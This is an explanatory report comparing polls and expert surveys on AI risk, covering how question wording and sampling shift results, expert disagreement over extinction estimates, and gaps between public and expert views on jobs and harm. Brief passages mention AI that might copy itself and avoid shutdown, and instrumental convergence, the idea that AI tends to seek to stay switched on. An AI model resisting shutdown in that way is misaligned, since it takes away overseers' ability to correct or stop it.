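Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster gives them, because agreeing is polite or takes less thought. This agreement bias inflates support for whatever the statement claims. Pollsters can detect it by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement. If 70% of one half agree that AI threatens humanity and 50% of the other half agree that it doesn't, then about a fifth of people would probably have agreed with both.

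YouGov asks how concerned people are rather than whether they agree or disagree, but some respondents may still lean toward the worried end of every scale. In April 2023, one in ten people were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes of extinction on YouGov's list, which included an alien invasion and a worldwide inability to have children. A few may fear all nine, but others probably answered "somewhat concerned" out of habit, and they are included in the 46% who were at least somewhat concerned about AI.

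Pollsters can also influence answers with a preamble, the text that introduces a question. In early April 2023, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 69%. Critics objected that the preamble gave only one side, so in its next poll YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three versions. Support was 57% with no preamble, 61% with the original one, and 60% when the preamble also quoted the letter's critics.

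With about 330 people in each group, differences this small could easily be chance. Support for a pause among people shown the original preamble was eight points lower in the second poll than in the first, so something other than the preamble mattered at least as much, perhaps the fading news about the letter. That news could also explain why the preamble had so little effect, since people who had already heard the warning learned nothing from reading it again. The test was also about a pause, and a warning might have more effect on how likely people think extinction is.

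The way a question describes AI may matter more. Rethink Priorities compared its results with a January 2023 Monmouth University poll that described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". In the Monmouth poll, 9% expected AI to do more good than harm, against 48% in the Rethink Priorities survey. The two figures are hard to compare because Rethink Priorities also offered more answer options, but Monmouth's description could well have made people more negative by suggesting a machine with a will of its own.

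### Who answers

Pollsters also differ in how they find people. For a probability sample, they select people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as home addresses, so that each person has a known chance of being asked. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, usually by joining a website that pays for surveys. The pollster then gives more weight to underrepresented groups until the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education and past vote. Samples from YouGov and Prolific are opt-in.

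Weighting can't correct for traits that the pollster leaves out of the weights. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. An online panel may well have too many AI users. If frequent users replaced never-users in a tenth of the sample, the overall share of people concerned would be 2.6 points too high. By 2026, though, heavy users in Annenberg's sample were less negative about AI than non-users, so the same imbalance might now make the public seem less worried than it is.

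The 2026 polls on jobs give no sign that opt-in samples exaggerate worry. Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel at random, found more people expecting job losses than YouGov did with an opt-in sample, though the questions differed slightly. Still, the type of sample can matter a lot. Monmouth and Rethink Priorities asked nearly the same question about whether a federal agency should regulate AI, and Monmouth found 55% support while Rethink Priorities found 70%. Wording can't explain much of that gap. The remaining explanations are the different samples and the three months of AI news between the polls.

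An audience that chose to hear about a topic differs from both kinds of sample. The 70% median after the Harvard talk came from 89 people who had gone to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and who answered both surveys.

### Which comparisons survive

YouGov's polls suggest that concern about extinction from AI was about the same in the spring of 2026 (45%) as three years earlier (46%). Those two figures come from nearly identical questions about concern. The 16% from 2025 comes from the question about the three most likely causes, so the apparent fall in 2025 and rise in 2026 are due to the different question.

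Repeating a question works because its wording should affect the answers in the same way each time. Two YouGov polls provide an early check on how much the wording matters. The first, in April 2023, asked 20,810 people about their concern after mentioning "profound risks". The second asked before mentioning any risks, and listed eight other causes alongside AI. The result was 46% both times.

Differences between groups who answer the same question can hold up even when the wording changes the overall numbers. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 and 30% of those 65 and older were concerned about AI ending humanity. In August 2025, when people could choose up to three causes, 21% of the younger group and 11% of the older group chose AI. The percentages were much lower on the second question, but younger people were about twice as likely to point to AI on both.

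The comparison between parties is less robust. In the August 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, which makes Republicans look more worried. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so fewer Democratic answers were left for AI. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without making people choose between dangers, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. Party views may have changed between the two polls, but making people choose between dangers can easily reverse which of two groups looks more worried about AI if they disagree about another danger.

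Comparing the public with experts is harder still. When asked for percentages, the tournament's public sample gave an estimate of AI risk between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger's first thought was that his team could have just asked random people on the internet. That similarity would mean little if odds and examples lowered the public's estimate 600,000-fold but barely changed the experts'. As of 2024, his team hadn't tried the version with odds and examples on either the superforecasters or the experts. An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement in a personal capacity, expected it to affect them less, because most of the experts already had views on AI risk and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. But wording can change experts' answers too. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a 2023 survey in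 which AI researchers' median date for AI matching humans at all tasks was 2047, but their median date for AI fully automating human labor was 2116.

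## What do experts believe, and how widely do they disagree?

The typical AI expert thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is low but far from negligible. Individual estimates range from almost 0% to almost 100%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who has put it below 1%. Median estimates also vary between groups, and the highest is more than 100 times the lowest. Part of that gap is real disagreement, and part arises because researchers asked different people about different disasters.

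### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

The much-quoted 5% estimate of the risk from AI comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 it emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Each respondent randomly received one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% for AI advances in general, 5% with a limit of 100 years, and 10% for the question about humans being unable to control advanced AI.

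These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could end humanity and can't be more likely than all of them combined. Researchers also gave the higher answer to the control question in 2022, so the difference probably isn't due to chance. Naming a particular danger seems to raise their estimates, as it raised concern among YouGov's respondents.

Their forecasts of timing depended just as much on how the question was asked. Half of the researchers named the year by which AI would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied that the same even chance was 34 years away.

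Researchers also disagreed widely. The mean answer to the general extinction question was 16.2%, three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. However, 68% thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one if AI came to outperform humans at everything, though almost half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. When it came to the speed of AI progress, 35% would feel most optimistic about humanity's future if it slowed down, and 38% if it sped up.

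Superforecasters were much more skeptical than AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 169 people made estimates alone, discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, the organizers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Rose Hadshar, who summarized the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The tournament used the usual definition of a catastrophe and defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left.

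In relative terms, the experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the near future. The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, 200 times the superforecasters' median. For extinction by 2100, the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'.

Doubts about whether AI will ever become powerful enough explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labor, or had transformed the world as profoundly. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times higher. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%.

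Skeptical forecasters argued that it would be extremely hard for an AI to kill everyone, since millions of people live in remote places and the AI would gain little from hunting them down. Others pointed to biological weapons and technologies that don't exist yet, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once. The two groups agreed more about what to do, and both gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity.

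### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to identify what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "skeptics" precisely because they disagreed, so the distance between them doesn't show how far apart experts usually are. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned were all domain experts, whom the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended. (Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of them consider AI a leading threat to humanity.)

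The two sides hardly converged. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and many participants didn't attribute their changes to the project's arguments. Lack of effort or understanding can't explain much of the remaining disagreement, since the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarize the other's case well.

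They also did not disagree mainly about the next few years. Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that even one of the best questions would, on average, close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

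The disagreement was largely about how quickly the world would change after AI became powerful. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave a 30% chance. A skeptic could therefore share many of the concerned group's fears and still see little reason for emergency measures now, because there would be centuries to prepare.

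The groups also started from different precedents. Skeptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that this was because anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory.

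Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. That is reasonable, but it means experts' opinions aren't fully independent, so agreement among fifty experts is weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached the same conclusion separately.

### LEAP's conditional forecasts

The institute now runs a larger and more regular project. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer many of the same questions. The project will run for three years, and most of its questions are specific enough that the organizers can eventually score the answers.

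LEAP's ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, covered catastrophic risk, using the same threshold of a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate results for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant, and the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, and the estimates rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 estimate rises more than twelvefold.

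Forecasters on both sides agreed that fast progress is dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, since smaller disasters might first frighten governments into acting. They also disagreed about how much of the world's total risk involves AI. The median expert attributed about 67% of it to AI if progress is rapid and 30% if progress is slow. Those with higher figures thought AI would soon play a part in almost any catastrophe, while those with lower figures thought the other dangers were large even without AI.

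Neither 2% nor 10% is the experts' overall estimate, because that also depends on how likely each scenario is. An expert who gave those two figures, and thought the scenarios equally likely, would put the overall risk at 6%. If she gave rapid progress only a one-in-four chance, she would put it at 4%. (Both sums ignore LEAP's moderate scenario.)

LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. LEAP's first report misstated this as a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would best match that scenario, as titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

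The chance an expert gives rapid progress can be quite different from the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid". Suppose she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% will if it doesn't. She should then expect a share of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. Another expert might be certain that progress won't be rapid, but also answer 26% because he thinks that many of the panel will choose wrongly.

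The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question because they could score it, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. That is a good reason to ask it, but correcting the report doesn't fix the answers. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it, so nobody knows how many panelists gave their own probability of rapid progress instead. titotal stresses that this was one question out of 18 and doesn't discredit the others. Still, the 23% can't be used to combine the forecasts for slow and rapid progress.

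### Catastrophes of different sizes

The Delphi study of 272 experts produced much more alarming numbers for a shorter period. Over three rounds in late 2025, participants rated 24 risks, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 18 of the 24 have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organizations and governments add no new safeguards. In *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), IDM told readers that AI could cause "an international catastrophe within five years".

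"Catastrophic" meant something much smaller here than in LEAP, where the threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Here, an event qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (which Hurricane Katrina did), or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

| Study | Who answered | What would have to happen | Deadline | Estimate |
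|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Tournament, in Hadshar | AI experts | More than 10% of humanity dies | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament, in Hadshar | Superforecasters | More than 10% of humanity dies | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Concerned group | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Skeptics | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
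| LEAP, in Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, if progress is slow | More than 10% of humanity dies | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP, in Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, if progress is rapid | More than 10% of humanity dies | 2100 | 10% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Delphi panel | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage, from AI with dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |

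The Delphi figure is also a mean, while the others are medians.

LEAP's experts are also worried when the threshold for harm is lower. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. For the experts, this implies a chance of roughly 15% by 2031, which is close to many of the Delphi estimates, although the two definitions differ. Superforecasters were skeptical in 2022 that AI would kill a large share of humanity, but their skepticism evidently doesn't extend to smaller disasters.

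The 18 risks shouldn't be added up because the categories overlap. An AI that helps a terrorist design a virus, for example, belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the risks were independent, 18 separate 10% chances would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely by 2030. According to the study, its percentages describe what experts believe, and slightly different definitions of severity could move some risks across the 10% line. Under a scenario with practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

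### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, sorted 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

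Karanam, who did most of the sorting, calls the result "a clear corrective to the media hype" in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Karanam adds that the 3% leaves out a larger group who worried about controlling advanced AI (4.0% of answers). Human disempowerment accounted for another 1.0%. Together, the three categories cover at most 8.4% of answers.

The UCL team's and AI Impacts' results are compatible, because the share of people who name a risk first is a very poor guide to the probability that the typical person gives it. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%, but all consider misinformation certain because it is already happening, and name it as their top worry. Nobody names extinction, yet the median probability is 5%. Now suppose that three researchers are sure AI will kill everyone and the other 97 think this impossible.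 Then 3% would name extinction, and the median would be zero.

In a survey by AI Impacts, about 86% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the 11 scenarios. The median researcher still gave extinction a 5% chance.

A 5% chance of extinction amounts to hundreds of millions of expected deaths, so a researcher who fully believed that number and ranked worries by expected deaths would probably name extinction first. Only 3% did. Researchers may not take their own guesses very seriously, or they may worry most about harms they can see. Few American voters who thought extinction was likely made AI a priority either.

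O'Donovan and colleagues object that surveys like AI Impacts' treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hide how uncertain and varied their views are. A single median does hide this, but the full set of answers shows a great deal of disagreement. Asking researchers to name one worry also hides differences, because a researcher who writes "jobs" might think extinction impossible or give it a 20% chance.

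### Who answered, and who didn't

Most of the researchers these teams invited never replied, and their views could differ from those of the people who did. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the people at the Harvard talk answered nearly the same question as the AI Impacts researchers, and their median answer before the talk was ten times as high. They weren't a sample of AI researchers, and they answered more than two years later, but an audience's interest in a subject can make a large difference to its answers.

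Katja Grace, in *FAQ*, argues that the AI Impacts survey, which she led, did not over-represent researchers worried about AI. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and every participant could claim $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the questions on extinction. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have joined to raise the alarm.

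This is good evidence that the 5% didn't result from worried people being more likely to volunteer, but weaker evidence about people who stayed away because they reject the subject. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined to answer because many took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace estimates that about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any.

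Grace also doubts that people who answer "5%" really mean a tiny number, since anyone rounding a tiny number to a whole percentage would write 0% or 1%. That is plausible, but only a test that gives AI researchers odds and examples could confirm it.

She rates the UCL survey's methods lower, partly because she puts its response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for hers. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which is the share of the 99,516 people invited who started the survey. 5.3% finished it, and about 4.3% were included in the analysis. Since 14% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted reached its last question, the fairest comparison is probably 14% with 5.3%. The UCL team offered no payment and says its respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative. A low response rate leaves more room for bias but doesn't prove it.

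### Are AI researchers the right experts?

Several researchers doubt that we can learn much about the actual risk from the AI Impacts results. Dietterich told Scientific American that most respondents probably don't carry out a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

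Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research rather than forecasting, but argue that their familiarity with the technology makes their guesses useful alongside other evidence. Grace adds that the survey disproved a common assumption that nobody working on AI was worried about extinction. The survey can show this even if the researchers forecast poorly, as long as they report their own opinions honestly.

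Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, to test whether they knew the arguments about catastrophic risk. One important argument involves instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. About 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

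Experts who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some experts may be skeptical because they don't know the research, rather than because they disagree with it.

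The evidence that learning the arguments for AI risk makes experts more worried is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so knowing the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. People who already fear AI also have more reason to read about how it could go wrong. When Field gave participants a short text that included an excerpt from Stuart Russell on the dangers, their views barely changed. One short text is a weak test, but the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration had 80 hours and could explain the opposing arguments, and their estimates of the risk still stayed near 0.1%.

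Experts appear much more worried if only AI safety researchers count as experts. In Field's survey, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) when asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Safety researchers have studied the question most closely, but people who think the danger is imaginary are unlikely to spend a career trying to prevent it, so most safety researchers would be worried even if the arguments were bad. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program that funded the study.

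The other experts weren't dismissive. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, for example, could find that concerning and still think that people who say 50% are overstating it.

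A forecast of extinction also depends on matters outside computer science, such as how governments respond to early accidents and how hard it is to kill people in remote places. LEAP includes economists and policy specialists partly for this reason. In its first three waves, though, profession made little difference to forecasts of AI progress. Of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, 7.8% showed statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Those waves didn't cover catastrophe, on which professions might disagree more.

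## Where do the public and experts agree, and where do they differ?

Americans are more alarmed than AI experts about some risks of AI, but not all. They are more worried about losing jobs to AI and equally worried about biased decisions, but they are much less likely to think that AI will put truck drivers out of work. They also see a lower chance of an AI disaster that kills dozens of people.

Only surveys that put the same question to both groups can show where the public and experts agree or differ. The most detailed comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October. The experts lived in the United States, worked on AI and had recently published or spoken at one of 21 AI conferences, some of which covered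 business, policy or ethics. The Forecasting Research Institute also puts many of its LEAP forecasting questions to the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers LEAP's eighth wave, from April and May 2026, and the report on the ninth wave adds a question about AI disasters.

In the table, a positive gap means that the public is more pessimistic. "Highly concerned" combines Pew's answers "extremely concerned" and "very concerned".

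| Source | Belief | Public | Experts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% | +31 |
| McClain and colleagues | Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% | +20 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Don't expect AI's overall effect on the US to be positive | 58% | 42.5% | +15.5 |
| McClain and colleagues | AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 35% | 20% | +15 |
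| McClain and colleagues | AI will lead to fewer jobs for teachers | 43% | 31% | +12 |
| McClain and colleagues | Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 66.7% | 68.4% | −1.7 |
| McClain and colleagues | Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% | −4 |
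| McClain and colleagues | AI will harm elections | 50% | 61% | −11 |
| McClain and colleagues | AI will lead to fewer jobs for lawyers | 23% | 38% | −15 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 35% | 62% | −27 |
| McClain and colleagues | AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% | −29 |

Every row gives shares of people except the one on AI-driven events, which gives probabilities. The smallest gaps could be due to chance. Chance is a plausible explanation for differences of less than about 3.5 points between Pew's two groups, or less than about five points on questions that Pew asked only half of each sample, such as those on elections and occupations.

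Members of the public are also more likely to answer "not sure", which can make them seem less worried than they are. On elections, 23% of the public and 9% of experts were unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, about two-thirds of each group expected harm, so the 11-point gap among all respondents almost disappears. Excluding unsure respondents shrinks the gap on truck drivers only from 29 points to about 23.

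The public and experts also have similar concerns about how AI will be governed. In Pew's survey, 58% of the public and 56% of experts were more concerned that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Majorities of both groups had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, or in American companies to develop it responsibly.

### AI's overall effect

Pew and LEAP both asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next 20 years, and their experts gave almost the same answer. In 2024, 56% of Pew's experts expected a positive impact, and in 2026, 57.5% of LEAP's did. Among the public, 17% expected a positive impact in Pew's study and 42% did in LEAP's, so the gap between the public and experts was 39 points in Pew's study and less than 16 in LEAP's. LEAP's superforecasters were the most positive group, at 69.8%.

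Differences between the two public samples are a more likely explanation than Americans warming to AI that much in less than two years, since Gallup found them cooling toward it. Pew recruits its panel at random, while people who agree to fill in long, repeated surveys about the future of AI may find the subject more appealing than most. Answer options may matter too, because a third of Pew's public chose "equally positive and negative". The size of the gap depends heavily on which members of the public researchers ask.

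### Jobs

In Pew's survey, 64% of the public and 39% of experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. But when Pew asked about ten particular occupations, an average of 45% of each group expected job losses. The two groups gave nearly identical answers about cashiers (73% each), journalists (59% of the public and 60% of experts) and software engineers (48% and 50%).

Experts may therefore expect about as much disruption as the public does but more new work to replace what disappears. 19% of them expected AI to increase the total number of jobs, compared with 5% of the public. (Pew picked the ten occupations, and they aren't a cross-section of the workforce, so experts may also expect most other jobs to be safe.)

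The disagreement about truck drivers probably comes from different views of what AI can do. When Pew asked about AI as it was in 2024, 51% of experts and 19% of the public thought it would do better than professionals at driving people around. This doesn't explain the disagreement about doctors. 41% of experts and 26% of the public thought AI would do better than people at medical diagnosis, but only 18% of experts expected fewer jobs for doctors, compared with 28% of the public. Experts seem to think AI will replace drivers but assist doctors.

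*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares numerical forecasts from academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, a little faster than the 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts. Each also expected labor force participation (the share of adults who work or are looking for work) to fall slightly, by about as much as an aging population would cause anyway. Differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreements within them.

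This is compatible with Pew's 25-point gap. Someone who expects AI to eliminate one job in 200 and someone who expects it to eliminate half would both tell Pew "fewer jobs". Most Americans expect job losses, but they may mostly have modest losses in mind, which would hardly show in a forecast for the whole economy.

The economists forecast larger changes under a rapid-progress scenario like LEAP's. In that case, they expected economic growth of 3.5% a year and a fall in labor force participation from 62% today to 55% by 2050. The experts as a whole attributed roughly half of that fall to AI, which amounts to around 10 million jobs.

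Economists and the public disagree more about what to do. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers, 37.4% supported a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), and 13.7% supported a guaranteed job for anyone who wants one. The public supported retraining and the two broader measures. The two groups could want different things for workers, or they could disagree about how a job guarantee would affect the economy.

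### How fast each group expects AI to improve

The widest gaps between the public and AI insiders concern future progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out at Anthropic, compared American adults with the company's staff. It found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

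A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adds that 10,980 adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff took part in August 2026, and that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. But on average, American workers thought AI could do 28% of their work by 2030, while Anthropic staff thought it could do 75%.

Anthropic's staff are not a representative sample of AI experts. They chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress, and they stand to gain if it comes. They also see more of the technology. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of other Americans said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. LEAP's experts, who come from many organizations, also expect faster progress than the public, but by a smaller margin. The median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030 among experts,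 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. All three groups gave similar forecasts for the end of 2026, so they disagree mainly about the years after that.

The economic forecasts from these studies are hard to reconcile. When Sacher and colleagues fed people's answers about their own work into an economic model, the median American's beliefs implied growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. Karger and colleagues asked for growth forecasts directly and got a median of 2.5% from both the public and AI company employees. Differences in who was surveyed and when are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Many people may think that AI will be able to do much of their work but that employers will be slow to use it. Others may never have connected their beliefs about their work with their beliefs about growth. Researchers can therefore find a large gap between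 insiders and the public if they ask about tasks, and almost none if they ask about growth.

The public expects slower AI progress than experts do, which helps explain why it sees less danger to truck drivers and a lower chance of an AI disaster. But this makes the public's worry about jobs harder to explain. Sacher and colleagues found that American workers and Anthropic staff who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both groups. That pattern suggests the public should be less worried about jobs than experts are, yet in Pew's survey the public was more than twice as likely to be highly concerned.

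Part of the answer may be that "experts" means different people in the two studies. Anthropic staff expect AI to do most of their work, so they should expect more unemployment than the public does if they reason about it as other Americans do. Pew's experts, who mostly worked at universities and answered two years earlier, expected fewer job losses than the public did. Whether the public looks too worried or not worried enough about jobs therefore depends on which experts it is compared with.

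### Major harm

Pew and LEAP appear to contradict each other about serious harm. In Pew's survey, the public was more likely than experts to say that AI would probably cause major harm to humans within 20 years, and 46% of experts thought it unlikely, compared with 18% of the public. In LEAP, the public gave a much lower probability than experts to a harmful event by 2050. (The public's figure was 35% both times, but this is a coincidence, since only LEAP's is a probability.)

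The most likely reason is that Pew didn't define "major harm", while LEAP set a low and exact threshold. A single plane crash can kill more than 50 people. LEAP forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power grids. An expert could easily think such a failure likely by 2050 and still tell Pew that major harm to humans is unlikely, if she took the phrase to mean something much bigger. People outside the field may rarely think about software errors in a power grid. If they picture machines turning on their makers when they hear about an AI-driven disaster, a one-in-three chance of that is already high.

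The expert panels also differed. Students made up 40% of Pew's experts, whereas LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists. LEAP also asked its question nearly two years later. To show how much the definition matters, a survey would have to ask the same people both questions.

There is no good evidence that the public thinks an AI catastrophe is more likely than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute reports experts' estimates of the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity, but no figures for the public. In the 2022 tournament, the public's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was between the superforecasters' and the experts', but it depended heavily on how the survey asked the question.

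### Dread and unfamiliarity

*Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, gives the best-known account of why laypeople and experts rank dangers differently. Slovic and his colleagues had people rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were and whether people could control their exposure. Two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the differences between hazards. Hazards rated high on dread if they seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfair in whom they hurt, and high on unfamiliarity if they were new, hard to observe and slow to cause harm.

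The more laypeople dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' judgments mostly followed the number of deaths a hazard causes in a year. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the students ranked them 17th. Slovic thought that laypeople's idea of risk included legitimate concerns that a count of deaths leaves out, such as fairness and the potential for catastrophe.

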